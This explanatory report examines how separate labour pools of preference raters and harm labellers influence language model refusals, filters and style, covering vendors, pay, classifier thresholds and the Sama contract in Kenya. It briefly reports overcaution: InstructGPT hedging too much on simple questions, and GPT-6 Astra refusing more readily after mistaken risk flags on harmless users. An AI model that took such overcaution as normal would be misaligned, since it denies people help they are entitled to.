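# How dividing annotation work between labour pools affects what language models learn

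## How human labels become part of a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Prediction alone does not make a model useful or careful, so developers train it further, partly on judgements that people are paid to make. Some of these people mark passages as hateful, violent or sexual, and others read several answers to the same question and choose the best. People who do either job are called raters (or "annotators" or "labellers"), and the raters who supply one set of labels form a rater pool.

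Developers can buy the two kinds of judgement from different workforces, in different countries and at different rates of pay. OpenAI, for instance, once bought harm labels under a contract in Kenya. This division of work gives rise to the claim under examination, that different pools imprint different values on different layers of a model's behaviour. A "layer" here is a part of what the model does, such as refusing or being chatty, and not one of the successive stages of calculation that engineers call the layers of a neural network. If the claim is right, one group's sense of what is offensive would shape the refusals, and another group's taste would shape the tone and helpfulness of the answers.

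### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text and adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's public summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference that later training makes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated facts about senators, gambling law and plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

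Instruction tuning teaches a base model to answer requests. Developers show the model many requests, each with a good reply, and train it to predict those replies. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 and whose method became standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with replies written by hired contractors. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other models, so human writers now have a much smaller part in this stage.

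### Choosing between answers

The next kind of label is the preference ranking, which records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater thinks better. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a full ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Lambert points out that the winning answer need not be correct; the rater only has to prefer it to the others shown. Some projects let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer on an eight-step scale, but training commonly uses only which of the two won.

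A separate network, called a reward model, turns these choices into a score. Developers train it to score the answers that raters preferred above the ones they rejected, and it can then score answers that no person has read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point. In this way, rankings by about 40 contractors on some 33,000 prompts helped to steer InstructGPT's answers to requests the contractors never saw.

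Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can leave out the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to adjust the language model itself, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. The correction is largest where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The raters' work stays the same, but anyone who later wants to identify their preferences has only the finished language model to inspect.

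### Marking a text as harmful

A rater assigning a harm label judges one text on its own, deciding whether it falls into a category such as hate, violence or sexual abuse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation system from such labels. The team defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided some of them by severity. The most severe grade of hate covers threats and calls for violence, and the next covers derogatory stereotypes. Neutral mentions of a group are acceptable, as are hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. Outside workers applied the definitions, and OpenAI's own auditors checked samples of their work. The team used the labels to train a safety classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a new text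 breaks one of the rules.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about Catholics. A harm rater might see a single joke, perhaps about a priest who steals from the collection plate, and would have to decide whether it demeans people because of their religion, regardless of whether it is funny. In OpenAI's scheme, this means in practice judging whether the joke is a derogatory stereotype or an acceptable mention. *ProGuard* (2025) reproduces the company's definition of hate, which names religion alongside race, disability and caste.

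A preference rater would see several answers to the same request and say which is best. The answers might be the joke about the collection plate, a milder joke about long sermons, and a polite refusal with an offer to joke about something else. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to work out what the user wanted and, during training, to put helpfulness to the user first, so the refusal would probably have come last. In the final evaluation they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the same person might well have moved the refusal up.

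A devout rater and a secular one could disagree about a joke both when labelling harm and when ranking responses. The harm label helps set the point at which a filter blocks a joke. The ranking affects which jokes the model tells and whether it tells one at all, since ranking a refusal first teaches the model to refuse. Harm labels and rankings therefore don't divide neatly, with one governing refusals and the other style.

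For InstructGPT, the same contractors ranked answers and labelled each one yes or no for features such as sexual content or denigration of a protected class. The researchers used these labels to evaluate the models. They dropped an earlier label, "potentially harmful", because applying it required contractors to speculate about how someone would use the text. Whether a given model relied on two separate pools therefore has to be checked case by case, because it cannot be inferred from the method.

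### Where human judgement enters

Human judgments first enter a language model when developers select its pretraining text. Developers discard much of what they collect from the web, in some cases as much as 90%, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Some filters are lists of banned words and websites. Others are classifiers, which rely on examples that somebody chose to represent good or bad text. The paper collects evidence that toxicity classifiers show racial and linguistic bias, and that quality filters built on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban places. If such a filter discards most of the religious humour written in some dialect, the model has little of it to draw on later, whoever ranks its responses.

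A safety classifier can check what goes into or comes out of a finished language model. In describing its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists refusals learned in training and system-level safety classifiers as separate defences. Anthropic reports that its 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying network, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two performed about equally in Anthropic's tests except where Fable 5's classifiers triggered, and there Fable 5 scored about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Although these safeguards target dangerous misuse rather than offensive jokes, they show that a product's visible behaviour can change while the underlying network stays the same. Harm labels used only to train an outer classifier would affect what users see without teaching the language model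 any values.

Preference rankings enter through the reward, or through the paired answers in DPO. They dominated the later training in 2022 but no longer do. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and AI feedback, where a model writes the labels or rankings instead of a human rater. Lambert says preference training still contributes mostly style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. That fits the half of the claim that concerns tone, and it suggests that any one pool of preference raters could shape only a limited part of a current model.

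The last stage is evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors who supplied training data grade the finished model, so these people were partly grading their own tastes. As a check, the team hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra partly on requests from human red-teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour. It counts unnecessary refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe answers, so someone has to decide which refusals were unnecessary. Evaluation can influence which version a developer releases and what the developer tries to fix next, although it doesn't itself change the network.

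### What the claim requires

For different pools to imprint different values on different layers of behaviour, four things must all be true.

**The pools judge differently.** Individual raters plainly judge harm differently. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people rate harm in AI systems, found that combinations of raters' demographic and psychological traits help predict their ratings. Education, for example, strengthened the influence of a prosocial outlook, and political differences were sharper in combination with people's experience of online toxicity. These individual differences make pools differ only if the pools contain different mixtures of raters. Two pools with the same mixture of devout and secular raters would call the priest joke hateful equally often, however much their members disagreed. The pools must also differ in how they make the particular judgement they are hired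 for. If a pool rates only harm, its members' unusual tastes in prose style would not affect its labels.

**The difference between pools is more than noise or effort.** The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, even though one company had screened and trained them for a single project. Any two batches of labels will therefore differ somewhat, and a gap between pools means little unless it is larger than the gap between two halves of the same pool. Effort is harder to rule out. A rater who hurries through the priest joke, or misses the pun because English is their second language, may mark it harmless, and that label looks the same as one from a rater who understood the joke and tolerated it. The mistake can still affect the model, but it is a fault in the data rather than evidence of anyone's values. Lambert also considers it an open question whether professional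 raters follow their instructions or their own convictions.

Instructions and aggregation affect how much of the difference between labour pools reaches the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three things a company may want from raters: to extend the company's own judgement to new cases, to provide evidence about facts or community opinion, or to decide with some authority of their own as representatives of the public. A company that wants the first will test raters against its own staff's answers and treat disagreement as error, which leaves little room for the raters' values. The OpenAI moderation project leaned towards this approach. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on borderline cases, rewrote the rules to reduce personal judgement, and retrained workers where audits found problems. They also warn that imprecise instructions lead workers to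 rely on their own opinions.

Aggregation, the rule that turns several raters' judgements into one training label, can erase or enlarge a difference between pools. If 20% of one pool and 40% of another consider the priest joke hateful, a majority vote of a large panel from either pool will almost always return "not hateful", which erases the difference. If the shares are 40% and 60%, the same rule gives the two pools opposite labels. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons had only one rater, so that contractor's choice went into the training data unchanged.

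Differences in how annotators label a behaviour carry over into that behaviour in the trained model. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. They suspected that this came partly from their own instruction to reward epistemic humility, which the reward model had picked up. An outside observer might have attributed the hedging to the contractors' temperament instead. The same team split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, so most of what they learned was common to all the contractors. But all five groups came from a single screened workforce, so the result doesn't show how well a reward model trained on one pool would predict the choices of another in a different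 country or on different pay.

The claim also depends on each pool influencing only its own layer, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Rankings can teach refusal as well as style, and a filter on the pretraining text can affect both. To trace an effect to one pool, researchers would have to change who supplied one set of labels, keep the prompts, instructions and training the same, and measure refusals and style separately.

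## Who does which labelling work, where, and for what pay

Technology companies rarely employ raters themselves and usually buy the work from several vendors at once. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* used public sources to identify 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, but many recruit worldwide, so a vendor's address is a poor guide to where its raters live.

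The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed data workers from 30 countries and found that they are generally between 18 and 30, earn little for their level of education and mostly live in low-wage countries (Rojas, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, AFP, October 2025). These findings cover all kinds of data labelling, including outlining pedestrians for driverless cars. Only some of these workers ever judge text or a chatbot's answers.

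Vendors find raters in three ways. Outsourcing firms put people on a payroll or a contract and manage them much like office staff. Crowd platforms post small tasks online for whoever takes them first. Professional networks recruit graduates and specialists and place them on projects. Silva uses only two categories, and counts the vendor Scale AI and the professional network Mercor as crowd platforms because people there also work by the project or the task. But unlike other platforms, the networks choose raters by credentials, which affects who ends up in the pool.

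### Outsourcing firms

Some people who join outsourcing firms expect an ordinary office job. James Oyange, who started at one in Nairobi at 25, told Cockerell (2025, *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*) that he thought he would work in customer service. The firm had hired him to watch violent and hateful posts and get them removed for social media companies. In the United States, many raters work from home, and some take the job because illness, disability or childcare rules out other work. These two routes produce very different workforces, though neither selects people for their values.

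Most of the detail about American raters comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members first, then distributed the survey through social media and worker networks. The survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed support for worker organisations as one of its aims. Workers with grievances may well have been more likely to answer, so the percentages describe the respondents, not American raters in general.

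The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Of those who gave their race, 80% were white, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that low-paid raters are in Africa or Asia.

An outsourcing firm decides which tasks its raters get, and can change them abruptly. One GlobalLogic rater spent a year learning to judge a chatbot's accuracy, tone and grammar before her tasks changed without warning and began to vary from day to day. Among respondents, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of them thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

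Telus scores its raters weekly on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the required accuracy was 97%. Raters held to such standards have little room to apply their own taste.

These firms mostly pay by the hour, but workers can be paid for less time than a task takes. A Telus worker who checks YouTube videos against the rules said that a video allotted five minutes earns five minutes' pay, however long it takes to watch. Another said Telus pays $12 to $14 an hour.

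### GlobalLogic's raters for Google

Pay can vary a good deal within a single contract. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, supplies people who rate, rewrite and test answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in Google Search. These workers have two grades, generalist and super rater. Google began building the super-rater team in 2023 with writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which relays an investigation by WIRED magazine.

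Other counts are lower. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, written by raters, puts the combined number of generalists and super raters at about 1,800, and The Nation (2025) put it at about 1,400 in May 2025. Late that summer, GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people, several of whom had complained about pay.

According to workers, super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those employed by subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity counted at least seven subcontractors. Generalists earned even less, although their tasks grew more complex, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. A difference in pay alone is not evidence that two raters have different backgrounds.

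Raters could get into trouble for comparing wages. A task lead on the super-rater team told Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on its online "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. An organiser estimated in The Nation that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. If so, perhaps one in seven of the people doing this work for Google were GlobalLogic raters.

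### Crowd platforms

On a crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client posts tasks in bulk and workers pick the ones they want. The platform pays workers the client's price minus a fee, according to the investor coalition ICCR. A worker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. The good tasks go quickly. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk from Michigan, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about leaving the computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. when well-paid work appeared. Because the tasks go to whoever is online and quick, the pool of workers may differ from one batch of labels to the next even if the client changes nothing.

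Clients check the finished work and pay only for what they accept. Platforms can also suspend workers' accounts, sometimes without explanation. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers on European platforms. Many were highly educated, and they were often migrants or people who look after relatives.

Pay by the task is hard to compare with an hourly wage. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, who works for five platforms, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. She would make $15 an hour on 25-cent tasks that take one minute each, but only $1.50 an hour on five-cent tasks that take two minutes each, not counting time spent looking for work. An older estimate cited in UCLA Anderson Review puts median pay on Mechanical Turk at $1.77 an hour.

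Rojas also reports that Remotasks, a crowd platform that Scale AI owns, pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told Silva that its safeguards keep earnings at or above the local minimum wage. The two statements cannot both be true of the same tasks, and only payment records could show which is correct.

### Kenya's Data Labelers Association

Some of Scale AI's critics belong to the Data Labelers Association, a group of about 800 workers based in Nairobi. The association is campaigning for employment contracts, fair pay, breaks and psychological support. Labellers say that Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 and still owes them money. Scale AI told Rojas that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for every completed task.

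Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described spending whole days looking at photographs of corpses and zooming in to outline the wounds. A model needs thousands of such annotated images to learn to write autopsy reports. The secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day. He then worked a second job playing an AI companion in sexual chats with strangers. Koebler writes that workers like these often earn just a few dollars a day.

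The accounts are good evidence that Kenyan workers handle very disturbing material for little money, but weaker evidence that they label content as harmful. A worker who outlines a wound in an image is not judging whether anyone should see it, and annotated pornography could help train a filter or simply teach a model to recognise what is on screen. Sama's work for OpenAI is the clearer case of Kenyans labelling harmful text for a language model.

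### Networks of graduates and professionals

Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier, DataAnnotation and micro1 recruit people for their expertise. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the recruits, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Developers want such people because, as models improve, judging the models' answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages takes more specialised knowledge. Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, has advertised for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can discuss computer code in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour.

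Joining the network does not guarantee work. One person who had used several platforms, including Outlier, described passing unpaid qualification tests and then getting no tasks. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that someone without it had marked down their answer. Managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average, which was less trouble than appealing. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its time limit expired and paid nothing.

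Some of the work doesn't fit the professional image, either. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). Its project for Meta, Musen, paid $21 an hour and, according to Futurism, employed some 5,000 data labellers at its peak. In November 2025 Mercor closed Musen and offered contractors similar work at $16 an hour (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Mercor said the new work would be steadier and have a higher limit on hours. Even the old rate was within the range that GlobalLogic's subcontractors paid, and the new rate is below that range. The new rate equals the minimum that Anthropic, which works with Surge AI, says it requires for its own labellers.

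Advertised rates run much higher. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects postings from vendors' job boards. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, another vendor. The site's main listing, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gave a median of $50 across all kinds of work. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week, a weaker source, put DataAnnotation's rates in April 2026 at $20 to $50 for generalists and $50 to over $100 for specialists. Advertisements don't show how many hours of work are available or how many applicants are accepted. Hard-to-fill specialist posts may also stay up longer, which would raise the median.

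Companies that hire experts do not always give them expert work. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a vendor that had wanted experts in areas of biology but gave almost all the same tasks to people without advanced degrees. Google encouraged raters to skip Gemini answers outside their expertise until late 2024, when it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. The shift towards expert raters has therefore changed who is in some pools more clearly than what they judge.

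The labour pools change over time. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which was getting about 30% of its revenue from Google, and in 2025 it cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced it would buy 49% of that company. The survey's respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer. Anyone tracing a model's manner to a rater pool would therefore need to specify the year. Mercor's client list also suggests that rival developers' models may learn partly from the same people.

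### Pay by country and task

None of the following figures comes from payslips. Workers gave some of them to journalists or researchers, and employers advertised others.

| Work | Country | Pay in US dollars | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks on five crowd platforms | Colombia | 0.05–0.25 per task | October 2025 | Worker's report to Rojas |
| Remotasks | Not stated | About 0.01 per task | October 2025 | News report by Rojas |
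| Data labelling of all kinds | Kenya | Often a few dollars a day | March 2026 | News report by Koebler |
| Telus raters | United States | 12–14 an hour | 2025 | Worker's report to AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Part-time employees of any vendor | United States | 14.60 an hour (median) | April–July 2025 | Survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Full-time employees of any vendor | United States | 21 an hour (median) | April–July 2025 | Same survey |
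| Independent contractors | United States | 20.50 an hour (median) | April–July 2025 | Same survey |
| Mercor's Nova project | Not stated | 16 an hour | November 2025 | Offer to contractors, in Ngo |
| GlobalLogic super raters, through subcontractors | United States | 18–22 an hour | September 2025 | Workers' reports, in Goreja |
| GlobalLogic super raters, direct | United States | 28–32 an hour | September 2025 | Workers' reports, in Goreja |
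| Outlier specialists | Not stated | 30–50 an hour | October 2025 | Advertised, in Rojas |
| Red-teaming | Open to US residents | 90 an hour (median) | December 2026 | Advertised, in AITraining.jobs |
| Surge AI, law, medicine and finance | Open to US residents | 300 an hour (median) | December 2026 | Advertised, in AITraining.jobs |

The contractors' median is based on only 21 answers. Hourly rates also overstate what many raters earn for their time. Across the whole survey, the median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they earned anything for time without work. Counting three unpaid hours a week would lower the $15 rate to about $13.60, and counting eight would lower it to about $11.75.

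Labelling vendors do not always guarantee the minimum wage. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, has assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list and found that only two did. Appen told Silva that it has since introduced rates that meet the local minimum everywhere.

### Who ranks and who labels harm

Some American workers who rank search results or chatbot answers are poorly paid, so the work does not divide cleanly between poorly paid workers abroad who mark harmful text and well-paid Americans who rank answers. Kirn Gill II, a Telus rater in Missouri, earns $14 an hour comparing two sets of Google search results and ranking them by how well they meet the user's needs. Ranking search results takes much the same judgement as ranking chatbot answers. At Appen, raters in the United States who worked on the model now called Gemini earned $10 an hour until a campaign in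 2023 won them $14.50.

Raters on similar pay also deal with harmful material. Seventy per cent of the survey's respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. One contractor on GlobalLogic's Google work described queues that included racism, mutilation, suicide and the sexual abuse of children, and said raters had no real choice about taking them for a long time. GlobalLogic's workforce for Google was therefore both judging chatbot answers and handling the kind of material that harm labels cover.

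Such a workforce may still divide according to which tasks people agree to do. Most respondents said they could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project. But 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign the form, and a Telus worker feared that opting out would leave no tasks. A former victims' advocate, who knows how to cope with sensitive tasks, always signs up for them. If people like these do most of the harm labelling while their colleagues stick to ranking, the harm labels come disproportionately from raters who can bear the material or who fear losing work if they refuse it. The two groups would then differ in makeup, but the survey did not test whether they judge harm differently.

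Better-paid workers encounter harmful content mainly through red-teaming. For roles open to US residents, Mercor's median advertised rate for this work was $50 an hour in December 2026, and another vendor, AfterQuery, had a median of $150. A former Outlier worker described having two hours to make a model misbehave and earning nothing if they failed. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits against Scale AI say the company required them to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Red-teamers mainly write prompts that make the model misbehave, rather than label harm, but they have to recognise a harmful answer when they get one, so their judgement of what is harmful can also affect the safety data.

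There is less evidence of workers in low-wage countries ranking answers. Fairwork found that crowdworkers in poorer countries face substantially worse conditions than those in rich ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client as well or better. This means some tasks go to both groups, but it does not establish that ranking is one of them. Outlier's advertisements for Malay speakers suggest that it may be, since a vendor that needs rankings in Malay will probably find many of its raters in Malaysia. But Oyange worked on harmful posts, and neither Kanyugi nor Asia described comparing a chatbot's answers.

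The two ends of the market look separate, since a Nairobi moderator and a $300-an-hour lawyer are unlikely to do each other's tasks. Between those ends, the same vendors buy both kinds of judgement from Americans earning roughly $14 to $32 an hour, sometimes from the same people.

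## How harm labels become filters and refusals

Raters who mark passages as hateful affect a chatbot indirectly, through a safety classifier that the developer trains on their labels. The developer can remove high-scoring texts from the chatbot's training data, block them when a user or the chatbot writes them, or use the scores to train the chatbot itself. How much the raters' judgement counts depends partly on which of these the developer does.

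### From written categories to a score

The developer writes the categories before any rater reads a text. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes a set of safety classifiers from Google, presents the written policy as a way to keep raters consistent and reduce subjectivity. But the policy also contains value judgements. For example, Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for politically sensitive topics that covers false information about government actions (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). OpenAI's 2022 scheme, developed by Markov and colleagues, had no similar category. They based their category of illegal sexual activity mostly on American law, and warned that much of their data came from a US-centric context. A Kenyan rater who followed their definitions faithfully would be applying an American standard.

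The developer also chooses which texts the raters see. Harmful text is rare in ordinary use, so OpenAI's team used the latest version of its classifier to find some. They sent raters a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts that scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts selected this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Raters therefore saw many more borderline cases than they would have in a random sample, and two labour pools seem most likely to disagree on those cases.

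OpenAI staff then audited the labels, treating their own answers as correct. For each category, they checked ten texts that raters had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored as probably undesired. The team also split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to find doubtful labels in the other half. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of these doubtful labels were wrong, raters relabelled the whole doubtful batch.

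Training turns the yes-or-no labels into a probability. Suppose a share *p* of a pool flags a certain kind of text, and the classifier gives that text a score *q* between 0 and 1. A common training method penalises the classifier by −log *q* for each rater who flagged the text and by −log(1 − *q*) for each who did not. The average penalty is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With enough labels on similar texts, the score approaches the share of the pool that would flag the text. This holds only if the developer keeps the individual votes, because a majority vote would round most shares to yes or no before training.

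OpenAI's 2022 classifier gave each text eight scores. Five matched the broad categories, and the other three covered sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

A classifier can also acquire a bias that no rater holds. An early version of OpenAI's classifier gave the words "black women" a high score for hate. Another model did the same with "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. Even if every one of those labels was right, the classifier would still have learned to react to the phrase itself. OpenAI's team reduced the problem by adding 69,000 artificial examples that aimed the same insults at both groups of people and objects such as a blanket.

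### How a threshold can outweigh the choice of pool

The developer sets a threshold, and the system acts only on scores above it. Suppose 30% of one pool and 60% of another would flag the joke about the priest and the collection plate. Classifiers trained on each pool's labels would give the joke scores of about 0.3 and 0.6, respectively.

| Threshold | Classifier trained on the first pool (score 0.3) | Classifier trained on the second pool (score 0.6) |
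|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Blocks the joke | Blocks the joke |
| 0.5 | Lets it through | Blocks the joke |
| 0.7 | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The choice of pool affects this joke only if the threshold falls between 0.3 and 0.6. A developer that chose a cautious threshold of 0.25 would block the joke whichever pool it had hired.

Changing the mix of training examples can have the same effect as changing the threshold. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its classifier pass some borderline texts it had previously marked unsafe. In the example of the joke, doubling the weight of every "not hateful" label would halve the odds each classifier gives to "hateful", even if no rater changed their mind. The score of 0.6 would fall to about 0.43 and the score of 0.3 to about 0.18, so both classifiers would let the joke through at a threshold of 0.5.

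Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and lets users choose whether to treat the controversial ones as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen team compared its largest version with labels from other developers, using F1, a measure that falls when a classifier either misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones. On prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset made by the chip company Nvidia, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Changing the setting could therefore bring the same model close to either developer's labels. The two datasets differ in their rules and texts as well as their raters, so the gap can't be attributed to the raters alone.

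Adjusting a classifier's threshold can fully compensate for a pool that is consistently stricter. If the share of annotators flagging each text were exactly twice as high in the second pool as in the first, a threshold of 0.5 for the second pool's classifier and 0.25 for the first's would block the same texts. A different threshold cannot compensate when the pools disagree about which of two texts is worse.

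Some evidence suggests that this happens. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters label the same online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each pool's labels, using the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the target score.

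The writer of one new comment supported LGBT causes and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control classifier scored it 0.520 and the LGBTQ classifier scored it 0.115. Another new comment asked how gay people doing what is natural to them could show a failure to love God. The control classifier scored that one 0.385 and the LGBTQ classifier scored it 0.733. With a threshold of 0.5, the control classifier would block only the first comment and the LGBTQ classifier only the second. Changing the control classifier's threshold could not make it match the LGBTQ classifier, because it would have to block the comment it scored 0.385 and pass the one it scored 0.520.

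These are extreme cases, since the researchers picked them from the comments on which the two classifiers differed most. Both comments seem to defend gay people, yet the LGBTQ classifier was more lenient on one and harsher on the other. That is hard to explain as a consistent difference in values, and part of the gap may come from chance or individual words. Still, the experiment shows that changing the pool of annotators can change which texts a filter blocks, in ways that changing the filter's threshold would not undo.

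### Blocked answers and learned refusals

A filter and a refusal can look much the same to a user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the priest joke. If the product filters answers, the language model may write the joke, but the classifier scores it at 0.6 and the product shows a warning instead. If the model has learned to refuse, it writes a sentence declining to tell the joke, because its training made that sentence likely. An engineer can loosen the filter by changing the score at which it blocks an answer, but loosening the refusal usually means training the model again.

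Developers can tell the model's refusals apart from the filters' blocks by switching the filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests that the company ran on the model without its system-level safeguards, so any refusals in those tests came from the language model. People who use ChatGPT normally get the model and its filters together, so researchers who study the public product could easily mistake a blocked answer for a refusal by the model.

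Deleting harmful text from the training data leaves the model less such writing to draw on, but doesn't teach it to decline a request. How much the developer removes depends on the classifier's threshold. For GPT-5, OpenAI used its Moderation API, which it also offers to other developers, together with other safety classifiers to help keep explicit and other harmful material out of the training data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports more briefly that it filtered the text "for quality and safety".

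Harm labels can also shape a language model's refusals through training. In one experiment, the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's judgements as feedback while training a language model, and found that the model became safer without losing overall helpfulness. This kind of training teaches the language model the classifier's distinction between safe and unsafe, which stays in the model's parameters even if the filter is switched off. The people who supplied the harm labels would then have some influence over refusals as well as the filter.

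OpenAI instead trains its main reasoning models directly on its written safety policies. This gives the staff who write the policies a more direct influence on refusals than raters who only apply them. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company's systems flag a user as potentially high risk. A mistaken flag could therefore make the model more cautious with a harmless user, even though the flag itself blocks nothing.

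### Sama's contracts with OpenAI

The best-documented case of low-paid workers labelling harmful text for a chatbot is in Kenya. Perrigo (2023) investigated it for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text. Some described child sexual abuse, torture, suicide and murder in graphic detail.

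The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one labelling sexual abuse, one hate speech and one violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most workers were junior labellers, known as agents, on a basic salary of about $170 a month. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. This came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 for an agent who met every target. Senior workers who checked the agents' labels could take home up to $2 an hour. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

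Sama disputed some of this. It told Perrigo workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, quality checkers, team leaders and staff benefits as well as wages. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

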